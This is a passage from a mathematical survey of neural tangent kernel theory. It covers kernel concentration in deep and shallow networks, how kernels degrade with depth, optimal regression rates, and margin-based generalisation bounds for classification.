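where Z is a standard Gaussian independent of the lower layers. Given those layers, the unit is exactly Gaussian and the neurons of the layer are independent. The heavy tail comes entirely from the random length ‖hₖ₋₁‖, and by the lemma this length is close to 1 except with probability exp(−cm/L). The sub-Weibull theorem describes the limit of extremely large values at a fixed width, and its constants depend on that width. In a network much wider than it is deep, the heavy part of the tail begins where almost no probability is left.

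Under the normal approximation to log ‖hₖ₋₁‖², deviations of t standard deviations become noticeably more frequent than for a Gaussian once t⁴ is comparable to m/k. At width 1,000, a unit with ten hidden layers below it exceeds five standard deviations about ten times as often as a Gaussian would, compared with only about 1.4 times as often at width 10,000.

A proof can therefore apply Bernstein's inequality to one layer at a time, with all lower layers fixed. *MLPs at the EOC* (Terjék and González-Sánchez, 2025) does this for every ingredient of the tangent kernel. (EOC stands for edge of chaos, the weight variance at which signals on average neither grow nor shrink, which for ReLU is the 2/m above.) The proof first divides by the lengths of the signals from below. The terms in the sum over neurons are then independent products of two sub-Gaussian variables, with a ψ₁ norm that does not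 depend on the lower layers. Bernstein's inequality gives the same bound for every possible state of those layers, so the bound also holds when they are random. The proof then multiplies by the lengths again to recover the original quantities, which requires all lower layers to be well behaved. A union bound adds up the failure probabilities of all layers. When depth is comparable to width, the lower layers are no longer likely to all be well behaved, so the proof has no high-probability event to condition on.

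The backward pass creates a further dependence between the two parts of the kernel, because the gradient at layer k contains the same weight matrices that produced the signal above layer k. Jacot and colleagues calculated the infinite-width kernel as if the two parts were independent, and later work justified this in the limit. Terjék and González-Sánchez prove an approximate version of this result at finite width, with an error that vanishes like 1/m. They use the Hanson–Wright inequality for the random output weights because the kernel is a quadratic form in those weights.

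### Layers that widen with depth

Terjék and González-Sánchez conclude that the hidden layers should become wider towards the output, with k²m neurons in layer k. For unit-length inputs and a single output, their kernel matrix, divided by n, is then within order L/√m of its infinite-width limit in operator norm, up to logarithms, with probability at least 1 − O(1/m). The entries of the limit grow like L, so the relative error is of order 1/√m at any depth. A 2024 theorem by Xu and Zhu covers every input on the sphere but, by their account, requires a width exponential in the square of the depth, which is a much stronger requirement.

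The factor k² comes from the angles between signals. In the infinite-width limit, ReLU layers shrink the angle between any two signals to about 3π/k after k layers, or some 5 degrees after 100 layers. One more layer shrinks it by a fraction of only 1/k. The random error of a layer with mₖ neurons changes it by a fraction of order 1/√mₖ, which is smaller than the systematic change only if mₖ is larger than k². In a test with 32-layer networks and 1,000 random pairs of handwritten digits, Terjék and González-Sánchez tracked the inverse of the distance between the two normalised signals. The error in this inverse distance stayed about the same from layer to layer when widths were proportional to k², grew linearly when they were proportional to k, and grew quadratically when they were constant.

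They call the quadratic growth necessary as well as sufficient, but for many purposes it doesn't seem necessary. The inverse distance grows linearly with k, so an error that also grows linearly is a constant relative error, and widths proportional to k already achieve this. The proof also adds the errors of successive layers as if they all had the same sign, which is how Allen-Zhu and colleagues' simpler argument lost a factor of L. In Hanin and Nica's measure, Σ 1/mₖ, widths of k²m keep the total below 1.65/m at any depth, while widths of km give about (log L)/m, which is only slightly worse. Constant width m gives L/m.

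The quadratic pattern makes the network very large. With m = 100 and 32 layers, the last hidden layer has 96,100 neurons, and the weight matrix below it has more than 8 billion entries. A convergence proof needs an even larger m. At large depth the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting matrix, divided by n, is about 3L/(4n), so an error of order L/√m is small enough only when m is at least of order n². As in the two-layer case, the factor of n² comes from bounding an n × n matrix entry by entry. If σ is the absolute value instead of ReLU, no neuron is ever off, and the variance of Qₖ falls from 5/m to 2/m. This agrees with their finding that the kernel of such a network concentrates better than that of a ReLU network.

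### The limiting kernel at large depth

Even when a network is so much wider than it is deep that its kernel is practically deterministic, depth degrades the kernel through its mean. In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) prove this for ReLU networks without biases. For any two distinct inputs on the sphere, the infinite-width kernel divided by its value on the diagonal tends to 1/4 as the depth L grows, at a rate of 1/L.

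The number follows from the shrinking angles. At layer j the angle between two signals is about 3π/j, so about 3/j of the neurons active for one signal are inactive for the other. Each later layer j therefore multiplies layer k's contribution to the kernel by about 1 − 3/j. The product of these factors from k to L is about (k/L)³, which averages 1/4 over all layers k.

This helps training because the normalised Gram matrix tends to a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 1/4 everywhere else, whose smallest eigenvalue is 3/4 for any number of examples. Near-duplicate inputs, which made λ₀ tiny in shallow networks, stop being a problem once the depth is well above the inverse of the angle between them.

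The same limit ruins prediction. A new input has a kernel value of about 1/4 with every training example, whatever the input is. For a network that starts with zero output and trains to convergence, solving the linear equation with this matrix gives the prediction

f(x) = (y₁ + … + yₙ)/(n + 3),

which is close to the average training label and does not depend on x. Every training label is fitted exactly, and the network has learned nothing else.

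St-Arnaud and colleagues argue that one can avoid this by matching the depth and the training time to the data. For predictions to still depend on x, they require L to be at most of order 1/√(1 − ρ), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the closest inputs after the first layer. They add early stopping because, at fixed depth, the smallest eigenvalue tends to zero as the sample grows, and training to convergence becomes unstable. Unlike earlier results of this kind, theirs does not assume that the data distribution has a density.

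The depth this condition permits depends on how close together the data points are. In the paper's example of about a billion random points on a sphere in 128 dimensions, there is at least a 96 per cent probability that no two points are close together, and 1/√(1 − ρ) is about 1.4. The paper treats this as a sign of stability, since the kernel matrix is near its well-conditioned limit after a few layers. For prediction it is a severe restriction, because the condition then allows only a small, fixed number of layers.

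## The tangent kernel at every input, and optimal rates for regression

The predictions of a very deep network collapse to the average label because of the kernel's values between a new input and the training inputs. Convergence proofs never use these values. They need the kernel only on the n training inputs, where a union bound over n² pairs costs a logarithm. Test error depends on the kernel everywhere. Divide the squared loss by n, as theorists usually do when the sample size varies. With vanishing steps, gradient descent then changes the prediction at any input x at the rate

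df(x)/dt = (1/n) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)),

where K is the tangent kernel of the current weights.

For a single new input, the union bound would still work, with n more pairs to cover. Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Implicit Bias of MSE Gradient Optimization in Underparameterized Neural Networks*, wanted to hold the width fixed while the sample grows, so they needed a bound for all inputs at once. An earlier bound by Huang and Yau held only on the training set and excluded biases. It also contained a constant that depends on how far the training inputs are from being linearly dependent, and that distance shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

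### Bernstein's inequality on a net of input pairs

Bowman and Montúfar's network has one hidden layer, biases, and an activation σ whose first two derivatives are bounded, such as tanh. All weights train. With zᵣ = wᵣ·x + bᵣ, and zᵣ′ for the input x′, the kernel at initialisation is

K₀(x, x′) = 1 + (1/m) Σᵣ σ(zᵣ)σ(zᵣ′) + (1 + x·x′)(1/m) Σᵣ aᵣ² σ′(zᵣ)σ′(zᵣ′).

The initial weights are independent and sub-Gaussian, with mean zero and variance one. Since σ grows at most linearly, σ(zᵣ) is sub-Gaussian, and so is aᵣσ′(zᵣ), because σ′ is bounded. Each term is therefore a product of two sub-Gaussian variables. Its ψ₁ norm is at most a constant B that depends on the activation, the largest input length and the tails of the weights. For one fixed pair of inputs, Bernstein's inequality gives

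P(|K₀(x, x′) − K∞(x, x′)| > t) ≤ 6exp(−cmt²/B²) for t ≤ B,

where K∞ is the mean of K₀ and c is a constant.

The second step extends this bound to a net. A γ-net of all pairs of inputs from a ball in d dimensions has about (C/γ)²ᵈ points, and the union bound keeps the error on all of them below order

B √((2d log(C/γ) + log(1/δ))/m).

The width must be at least of order d log(1/γ), so that the Gaussian part of Bernstein's inequality applies.

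Lipschitz continuity then takes care of the inputs between the points of the net. Bowman and Montúfar show that K₀ changes by at most Λ times the distance between two pairs of inputs. With high probability Λ is of order √d + √(log m), about the length of the longest weight vector among the m neurons. They take γ of order 1/(Λ√m), so that moving to the nearest point of the net adds an error of only 1/√m. Because γ enters the bound only through a logarithm, a much larger Λ would hardly matter. Altogether, with probability at least 1 − δ,

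|K₀(x, x′) − K∞(x, x′)| is at most of order √(d/m) for all x and x′,

up to logarithms.

The width needed to cover every input grows with the dimension d. With width m = 10⁶, a net with spacing 1/m, and constants of 1, the logarithm of the number of events in ten dimensions is 2d log m ≈ 276, compared with log n² ≈ 18 for n = 10,000 fixed training inputs. The same accuracy therefore takes 15 times the width, or about 1,200 times for images of 28 × 28 pixels. The bound over every input does not depend on n.

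During training the kernel changes at a rate of order 1/√m, so after time t it has changed by order t/√m at every input. The proof of this part bounds the growth of the weights directly, with no further randomness, and works as long as t is at most of order √m.

### Learning with fewer weights than examples

Bowman and Montúfar use the uniform bound to track the error over the whole input distribution. The kernel K∞ defines an operator, with eigenvalues σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, that maps a function g to the average of K∞(x, x′)g(x′) over random inputs x′. If the kernel were exactly K∞ and the sample infinite, the error along the k-th eigenfunction would shrink like exp(−σₖt). A deviation of the kernel at time s adds an error, which later training shrinks by a factor of exp(−σₖ(t − s)). A persistent deviation of size ε therefore adds an error of at most order ε/σₖ. The kernel can thus deviate more from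 K∞ without causing a large error along eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues, and this bound does not depend on the smallest eigenvalue λ₀.

The finite sample is the other source of deviation. The error function depends on the training data, so a bound for one fixed function is not enough. Bowman and Montúfar instead use uniform convergence over all networks with bounded weights, at a cost of order √(p/n), where p is the number of weights. To learn every direction with eigenvalue σₖ or more, up to a squared error of ε, their theorem asks for

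m of order d/(εσₖ⁴) and n of order p/(εσₖ⁴).

With σₖ = 0.1, ε = 0.01, d = 10 and constants set to 1, the result requires ten million neurons and about 10¹⁴ examples. The labels must also be noise-free values of a fixed function. The result is interesting mainly because it applies the tangent kernel to networks with fewer weights than examples, whereas most convergence proofs need far more weights than examples.

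### Deep networks and the dependence between layers

In a deep network, layer k's part of the kernel is a product of two inner products. One is between the signals that enter the layer for inputs x and x′, and the other is between the gradients that come back from the output. The terms in each inner product are not independent, because they share signals and weight matrices, as in the deep ReLU networks above.

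*Overparametrized Multi-layer Neural Networks* (Xu and Zhu, 2024) proved a uniform bound for deep ReLU networks. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the approach to activations that are bounded and have two bounded derivatives, such as tanh and the sigmoid. It splits the error into three parts. For the forward signals, it proceeds layer by layer on a net with spacing 1/√m, then uses Lipschitz continuity to cover the rest of the sphere. For the output weights, it uses the Hanson–Wright inequality, as Terjék and González-Sánchez do.

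The third part concerns the weights in the middle. The backward inner product contains the sum

(1/m) Σᵣ σ′(wᵣ·h(x)) σ′(wᵣ·h(x′)) · wᵣᵀAwᵣ,

where h(x) is the signal from the layer below and the matrix A depends only on lower layers. Each weight vector wᵣ appears in the activation derivatives and again in the quadratic form. Zhou and colleagues remove this dependence by applying the Hanson–Wright inequality to wᵣᵀAwᵣ for every neuron r and every pair of inputs in a net. With high probability all these forms are close to the trace of A, so the trace can replace them whatever values the derivatives take. What remains is an average of bounded terms that are independent once the lower layers are fixed.

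Up to factors that depend on depth, A has Frobenius norm 1/√m and operator norm 1/m. For a deviation of log m · √(d/m), the Gaussian part of the inequality has exponent d log² m, and the exponential part has exponent log m · √(dm). Once m exceeds d log² m, the Gaussian exponent is smaller and determines the bound. This exponent is more than enough for a union bound over about m²ᵈ⁺¹ events, because the logarithm of the number of events is only about 2d log m.

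The resulting uniform error is Cᴸ√(d/m) for every layer, up to logarithms, where C depends on the activation. The factor Cᴸ appears because the proof assumes that every layer amplifies the errors from the layers below as much as possible. For tanh, the backward part alone contributes a factor of about 2.5 per layer, or 11,000 over ten layers. The chi-square argument for ReLU signals avoided this kind of worst-case multiplication, so a bound with a milder dependence on depth may exist here too.

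### ReLU: counting patterns instead of using a net

The Lipschitz step fails for ReLU networks, whose kernel jumps when neurons switch. Proofs can count activation patterns instead. In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, each neuron switches on a plane through the origin, and m planes cut d-dimensional space into at most

2 [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, d−1)]

regions, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b objects from a. All inputs in one region have the same pattern. A thousand neurons in three dimensions produce at most 999,002 patterns, not 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The list of patterns itself depends on the random weights, so a direct union bound is not legitimate. The standard remedy compares the network with an independent copy of itself and then uses only the randomness of which copy each neuron belongs to.

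For shallow networks of this type, *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression* (2024) proves that, at initialization, the share of neurons that are on for both x and x′ is close to its mean for all pairs of inputs. It proves the same uniform closeness for the share of neurons that start within R of their switching point. If the initial weights have standard deviation κ, the mean of this second share is about 2R/(√(2π)κ). Du and colleagues used this estimate at the training inputs, and here it limits the number of switches at every input. The proof does not require the kernel to be continuous. A 2026 successor, *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials*, uses the same two results for the same type of network to reach a nearly optimal error rate when the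 target is a low-degree polynomial.

For deep ReLU networks, Xu and Zhu show that the number of patterns is still only polynomial in m, although the network has mL neurons. Their uniform error, as Zhou and colleagues report it, is of order

Cᴸ/m^(1/6) + √(dL log m/m), for m at least of order d² exp(L²).

The second term accounts for the number of patterns. The first is much larger. With its constant set to 1, an accuracy of 0.01 takes 10¹² neurons, whereas an error of 1/√m would take 10,000. The width condition is mild for three hidden layers, where exp(L²) is about 8,100, but for ten layers exp(L²) is about 3 × 10⁴³.

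| Result | Activation | Inputs | Error, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and Montúfar | Smooth, one hidden layer | All in a ball | √(d/m) |
| Xu and Zhu | ReLU, deep | All on the sphere | Cᴸ/m^(1/6) + √(dL/m) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Smooth and bounded, deep | All on the sphere | Cᴸ√(d/m) |
| Terjék and González-Sánchez | ReLU type, deep, layer k has k²m neurons | Any finite set | L/√m |

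The last row suggests that the exponent 1/6 comes from the method of proof, since ReLU kernels reach 1/√m on finite data sets of any size. But no result in this table proves that rate for deep ReLU networks at every input. Terjék and González-Sánchez point out that an argument based on finitely many patterns is unlikely to extend to activations that are not piecewise linear.

### A deep network that follows its kernel

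The uniform bound lets Zhou and colleagues compare a trained network with a much simpler algorithm, kernel gradient descent. It starts from the zero function and repeats

g ← g − (η/n) Σᵢ (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ) K(·, xᵢ),

with the fixed infinite-width kernel K. No weights appear, and the predictions are linear in the labels. Statisticians already know how well this algorithm predicts.

The theorem assumes inputs on the unit sphere, labels between −1 and 1, and L hidden layers of width m with a bounded smooth activation and no biases. The output weights stay fixed. The initialisation is Gaussian but symmetric: in the last hidden layer, the second half of the neurons copies the first half, and their output weights have the opposite sign. The network therefore starts at exactly zero. The step size η is at most C⁻ᴸ. Write τ = ηT for the training time after T steps, and suppose that τ is at least 1 and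 at most n/(Cᴸ log(n/δ)). Then, with high probability over the initial weights and the sample, the mean squared difference between the network and kernel gradient descent on new inputs is at most of order

Cᴸ d τ⁴ log² m / m,

provided that m is large enough to make this quantity small.

The proof uses two intermediate models: the network's linear approximation around the initial weights, and kernel gradient descent with the random finite-width kernel. The squared error between the network and its linear approximation is of order τ³/m, and that between the two intermediate models is of order τ⁴/m. The remaining error comes from replacing the random kernel by its limit. If two kernels differ by at most ε everywhere, their predictions after time τ differ by at most order τ²ε. Each step adds an error of ηε directly, which gives one factor of τ. The second factor arises because the predictions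 on the training inputs then differ too, which affects all later steps. With ε of order √(d/m), the squared error from this replacement is of order dτ⁴/m.

This result doesn't depend on the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ either. The weights stay near their starting point because training stops, rather than because the error decays exponentially. Each small step lowers the loss by at least η/2 times the squared length of the gradient, and the loss starts at 1/2 or less. The squared gradient lengths therefore add up to at most 1/η, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the squared distance travelled after k steps is at most ηk (Zhou and colleagues prove a bound of 4ηk). Near-duplicate inputs no longer matter, but the theorem doesn't guarantee zero training error.

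The symmetric initialisation limits what the result shows about deep networks. The two halves of the last hidden layer cancel in both the output and the gradients of all lower layers, so those gradients are initially exactly zero at every input. The limiting kernel is therefore that of the last hidden layer alone. The lower layers move later, but their movement has no effect in the limit, and to leading order they act as fixed random features. Using two complete copies of the network with opposite signs would also make the initial output zero and would keep all the gradients, but the combined network would no longer be fully connected.

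The factor d may be partly avoidable. For an average over test inputs, the kernel only has to be accurate between the n training inputs and most test inputs. Combining a bound for single pairs with the triangle inequality for Orlicz norms would probably replace d by log n in this step, although other parts of the proof still need a width of order d.

### The source condition and the capacity

How well kernel gradient descent predicts depends on two numbers. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the averaging operator for the limiting kernel. The target is the function that gives the mean label for each input. Kernel gradient descent learns the target's component along the i-th eigenfunction at speed λᵢ.

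The source condition measures how well the target fits the kernel. If cᵢ is the target's component along the i-th eigenfunction, the condition with exponent β > 0 says that

Σᵢ cᵢ²/λᵢ²ᵝ ≤ B²

for some constant B. The components must be small wherever the kernel learns slowly, and a larger β demands more. At β = 1/2 the target lies in the kernel's own function space, which means that a linearised, infinitely wide network could represent it by moving its weights a finite distance.

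The capacity γ, between 0 and 1, measures how many directions the kernel can learn at a given speed. It requires that Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ), which is roughly the number of eigenvalues above λ, grow no faster than λ^(−γ) as λ shrinks. This holds if λᵢ falls like i^(−1/γ), and it always holds for γ = 1 because the eigenvalues have a finite sum. For a ReLU network's tangent kernel on the sphere, the non-zero eigenvalues fall like i^(−d/(d−1)), so γ is (d − 1)/d, which is close to 1 unless the dimension is small.

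After training time τ, the algorithm has learned the directions with eigenvalues above about 1/τ. By the source condition, the squared size of everything else is at most B²τ^(−2β). The learned directions number about τ^γ, and noise in the labels adds an error of order 1/n for each of them. The excess risk is therefore of order

τ^(−2β) + τ^γ/n.

The two terms are equal at τ = n^(1/(2β+γ)), where the excess risk is

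n^(−2β/(2β+γ)).

This rate is minimax-optimal, meaning that no method of estimation has a better rate for the worst target that satisfies the two conditions.

The theorem requires τ ≤ n/(Cᴸ log(n/δ)) to ensure concentration over the examples. This condition has the same form as the matrix Chernoff condition on the width, with n independent examples in place of m neurons and 1/τ in place of λ₀. At the best stopping time, it can hold for large n only if 2β + γ > 1, which the theorem also assumes.

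The network also has to stay close enough to its kernel. For dτ⁴/m to be no larger than τ^(−2β), the width must be at least dτ^(2β+4). Zhou and colleagues' second main theorem accordingly requires, up to logarithms,

m ≥ Cᴸ d n^((2β+4)/(2β+γ)).

When β = 1/2 and γ = 1, the target lies in the kernel's function space and the capacity condition imposes no restriction. The best training time is √n, the excess risk falls like n^(−1/2), and the width must be Cᴸ d n^(5/2). For n = 10,000 and d = 100, that is 10¹² neurons per layer even without the factor Cᴸ.

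The full statement is more demanding still. It requires

n ≥ (12/δ) · (18(2β + γ)/(2β + γ − 1))^((4β+2γ)/(2β+γ−1)),

which for this case and δ = 0.01 is 1,200 × 36⁴, or about two billion examples. The bound on the excess risk also carries a factor of log⁴(n/δ). With its constant set to 1, it falls below 1/2, which a network that always outputs zero already achieves, only when n reaches about 10¹³. The theorem establishes the rate but gives no usable bound for any realistic sample.

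The activation also restricts the possible targets. A tanh network without biases is an odd function of its input, so it cannot learn a target with an even part, such as x₁², and such a target fails the source condition for every β. Appending a constant coordinate to every input removes this restriction. The eigenvalues for tanh also fall faster than any power of i, so a target with only a limited number of derivatives generally fails the condition for every β > 0.

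### How shallow networks compare

For networks with one hidden layer, the optimal rate was already known. *Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime* (Nitanda and Suzuki, 2020) proves it for β between 1/2 and 1, with a single pass over the data and a width exponential in n. Nguyen and Mücke later proved it for full gradient descent with a polynomial width. The table compares Nguyen and Mücke's width, as given by Zhou and colleagues, with the width for deep networks, omitting constants, logarithms and the factor Cᴸ.

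| β | γ | Training time | Excess risk | Width, one hidden layer | Width, deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 | n^(2/3) | n^(−1/3) | d⁵n^(4/3) | dn³ |
| 1/2 | 1 | n^(1/2) | n^(−1/2) | d⁵n^(1/2) | dn^(5/2) |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | n^(2/3) | n^(−2/3) | d⁵n^(2/3) | dn^(10/3) |
| 1 | 1 | n^(1/3) | n^(−2/3) | d⁵n^(2/3) | dn² |

When β = 1/2 and γ = 1, the two widths are equal at n = d². For larger samples the shallow theorem requires far fewer neurons. Its proof controls the capacity of the random finite-width kernel itself, which is possible because the neurons' contributions are independent. Zhou and colleagues avoid that step, which they consider hard to extend to deep networks, and instead require the two kernels to agree closely at every pair of inputs. The fourth power of τ in their width comes largely from this simpler comparison.

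Kohler and Krzyżak had come close to an optimal rate for deep networks with smooth activations, under the classical assumption that the target has about p derivatives. They combine many small networks linearly. The number of networks grows with n, and their total size is n to the power cL(2p + d)⁴ for some constant c. For p = 1, d = 10 and L = 1, the exponent is 20,736c.

Zhou and colleagues extend their theorem to stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example per step. The required width grows by another factor of τ, and the random gradients add an error of order η, the step size, so η has to shrink with n. For β = 1/2 and γ = 1, η is of order n^(−1/2), and training computes about n gradients, one per step, compared with about n^(3/2) for full gradient descent.

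They also ran full gradient descent on a small regression problem, with inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere in five dimensions and the target 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂x₃ + 0.04x₄² − 0.04. They trained networks of width 64, 128, 256 and 512, five times each. Wider networks stayed closer to kernel gradient descent, and their test errors approached the kernel's. The squared distance from the initial weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of epochs, as the bound 4ηk suggests. The widths tested are many orders of magnitude below what the theorem requires, so the agreement supports the mechanism and suggests that the theorem requires far more width than necessary. However, the target is a noise-free quadratic polynomial, which is an easy case for a kernel.

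## Test error in classification: from 1/√n to 1/n

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* that the regression rates above also hold for deep ReLU networks. Classification with labels y = ±1 is easier in one respect, because only the sign of f(x) has to be right. If the network fits its training set perfectly, its test error equals the generalisation gap, so it is enough to bound the gap.

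### How far the weights travel

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) studied the two-layer network of Du and colleagues on random examples. They multiplied the initial weights by a small factor κ so that the initial outputs are close to zero. Their bound comes from two short calculations for the linearised network.

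Let J again be the n × md matrix of the predictions' gradients at the start, so that H(0) = JJᵀ. Among all weight changes V that fit the labels, meaning JV = y, gradient descent finds the shortest one:

V = JᵀH(0)⁻¹y, with ‖V‖² = yᵀH(0)⁻¹JJᵀH(0)⁻¹y = yᵀH(0)⁻¹y.

In a wide enough network the true weights travel nearly the same distance, and H∞ can replace H(0).

The other calculation uses Rademacher complexity. For a class F of functions and a sample x₁, …, xₙ it is

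(1/n) E sup_{f in F} Σᵢ εᵢ f(xᵢ),

where the εᵢ are independent fair signs. It measures how well some function in the class can match pure noise. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the prediction. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a test loss of at most its training loss plus twice the complexity plus 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)). The last term comes from McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function of independent variables that changes little when one of them changes.

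For the linearised network with weight changes of length at most B, the best match with the signs ε is B‖Jᵀε‖/n, and

(B/n) E‖Jᵀε‖ ≤ (B/n) √(E εᵀH(0)ε) = (B/n) √(tr H(0)) ≈ B/√(2n),

because every diagonal entry of H∞ is 1/2. Doubling this and setting B² = yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y gives the leading term of the theorem,

√(2yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y/n).

A further term is of order √(log(n/(λ₀δ))/n). The sum bounds the test loss and, for labels ±1, the classification error. The width m does not appear in this bound. Neurons that switch on or off make the real network non-linear, but the error they add shrinks as 1/√m.

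The leading term is small when the labels come from a simple function. For a linear target β·x, the square root of yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y is at most 3‖β‖ for any sample size and any λ₀. With ‖β‖ = 1 and n = 50,000, the leading term is then at most 0.019. For (β·x)ᵖ with even p, the bound is 3p‖β‖ᵖ. The theorem does not cover cubes because the expansion of H∞ given earlier contains only the powers 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

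For random ±1 labels, by contrast, yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y averages to the sum of the inverse eigenvalues 1/λᵢ. The eigenvalues add up to n/2, so this sum is at least 2n, and the leading term is typically 2 or more. This is useless as a bound on a probability, which is never more than 1. The bound must fail here because no classifier can predict random labels better than chance.

Arora and colleagues tested the measure on two classes each of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small colour photographs). They replaced a growing portion of the labels with random ones, trained to convergence, and compared the test error with the leading term, which can be computed without training. The two rose with nearly the same trend. In a related experiment, training was faster with the true labels, which lay mostly along the top eigenvectors of H∞, than with random labels, which spread almost evenly over all eigenvectors.

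### What a small λ₀ does to the bound

The measure equals Σᵢ (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ, where vᵢ are the eigenvectors of H∞. If the labels point along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, the measure is n/λ₀ and the leading term is √(2/λ₀), which is never below 2. Real labels need not be that bad, but a little noise puts some weight on every eigenvector. If each label flips with probability 5 per cent, the square of the leading term is at least 0.76 on average at every sample size, by the trace argument, and far larger when H∞ has many tiny eigenvalues.

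λ₀ matters even for clean labels, through the conditions of the theorem. The initial scale κ must be at most of order λ₀δ/n, the width at least κ⁻² times a polynomial in n, 1/λ₀ and 1/δ, and the number of steps of order n²/λ₀² up to logarithms. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, call a positive λ₀ a strong assumption, because λ₀ tends to zero as the sample grows. So the more data there is, the more demanding the theorem becomes, even where two near-duplicate inputs have the same label and should do no harm.

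### A margin instead of an eigenvalue

Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent*, avoid the eigenvalue. Suppose that every neuron with initial weights w moves in a direction v(w), a vector of length at most 1, multiplied by the neuron's output sign. In an infinitely wide network this changes y·f(x), to first order, at the rate

y · E[v(w)·x 1{w·x > 0}],

where the average is over Gaussian w. The data have a tangent-kernel margin γ if some choice of v makes this rate at least γ for essentially every example that the distribution can produce. Since a random neuron is on for half the inputs, γ is at most 1/2. If a linear rule separates the classes with margin γ₀, a constant v gives γ = γ₀/2.

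A harder example is the noisy XOR distribution. Exactly one of the first two coordinates of the input is non-zero, and the label records which one. The other d − 2 coordinates are random signs, up to scale. No linear rule separates the classes, but Ji and Telgarsky construct a v with margin at least 1/(60d). For random labels on n inputs the margin is at most of order 1/√n. (They print the bound as 1/√(20n), for a slightly more generous notion of margin. That constant can't be right, because orthonormal inputs have a margin of exactly 1/√(2n) for every labelling. Markov's inequality gives √(5/n) with probability 0.9.)

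The training loss is the logistic loss ℓ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)), where z = y·f(x). The proof compares gradient descent with a reference network, obtained by moving every neuron a distance of order 1/(γ√m) along v. At initialisation, the gain in margin on each training example is an average of m independent terms between −1 and 1, with mean at least γ. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the n examples, a width of order log(n/δ)/γ² keeps all these averages above γ/2 with probability at least 1 − δ. This requires controlling only n averages to accuracy of order γ, whereas the Gram matrix proof had to control n² entries to accuracy λ₀/n.

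A convexity argument does the rest. In each step, either the training loss is already small or the weights get closer to the reference network, and the total distance available is only of order 1/γ. The average training loss after T steps is then of order 1/(γ²T), up to logarithms, as long as few neurons switch. The switching condition sets the final width. With

A = √(2 log(4n/δ)) + log(4/ε),

a width of 65,536 A²/γ⁸ and 32A²/(γ²ηε) steps are enough, and the best network along the way has a test error of at most

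2ε + 16A/(γ²√n) + 6√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − 4δ. The width depends on n only through logarithms. Some power of 1/γ is unavoidable in this kind of proof. On the noisy XOR data, a network with fewer than about √d/4 neurons has probability 1/2 of an initialisation whose gradients don't separate the classes at all. There is a wide gap between that lower bound, which is of order γ^(−1/2), and γ⁻⁸.

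### Why Hoeffding's inequality stops at 1/√n

If a fixed classifier with true error p makes no mistakes on n independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality bounds p by √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) with confidence at least 1 − δ. For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.0068. As with the rare events discussed earlier, Hoeffding's inequality does not use the variance.

Here the variance is p(1 − p), which is at most p. Write p̂ for the error on the sample and s = log(1/δ). Bernstein's inequality for bounded variables then gives

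p ≤ p̂ + √(2ps/n) + 2s/(3n).

The unknown p now appears on both sides. The root is at most p/2 + s/n, since a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean. Moving p/2 to the left and doubling leaves

p ≤ 2p̂ + 10s/(3n).

With p̂ = 0, this bound is 0.0003, about 22 times smaller than Hoeffding's, and the advantage grows like √n. If the sample error is 10 per cent, the advantage does not grow this way, because p cannot be small either and the root is again of order 1/√n.

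The argument also applies to any loss ℓ that takes values between 0 and M, because then ℓ² ≤ Mℓ, so the variance of the loss is at most M times its mean. This step fails for losses without an upper bound, which need other tools.

A trained network depends on its training examples, so concentration bounds for a fixed classifier do not apply directly to its training error. Ji and Telgarsky show the simplest way around this with their second algorithm, stochastic gradient descent that uses each example only once. The current weights are then independent of the next example. Their analysis uses the loss −ℓ′(y·f(x)), which lies between 0 and 1, and the probability of a mistake is at most twice its mean. The differences between expected and observed loss sum to a martingale, and the variance of each step is at most the expected loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, a martingale version of Bernstein's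 inequality bounds the sum of the expected losses by four times the sum of the observed losses plus 4 log(1/δ). The average test error over the course of training is therefore of order 1/(γ²n) up to logarithmic factors, and polylogarithmic width is enough to achieve this.

Full gradient descent reuses every example, so the proof needs a bound that holds over a whole class of networks. Both terms of the Rademacher bound are of order 1/√n. Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010) prove a sharper version for smooth losses, analogous to Bernstein's inequality. Let 𝓡 be the complexity of the class and r the test loss of the trained network. The logistic loss satisfies ℓ′(z)² ≤ ℓ(z)/2, so where the loss is small, its slope is also small. Among networks with loss at most r, the losses therefore vary less than the outputs do, by a factor of order √r. With zero training loss this gives, up to logarithmic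 factors, r ≤ √r · 𝓡 and hence r ≤ 𝓡², so if 𝓡 is of order 1/√n, the test error is at most of order 1/n.

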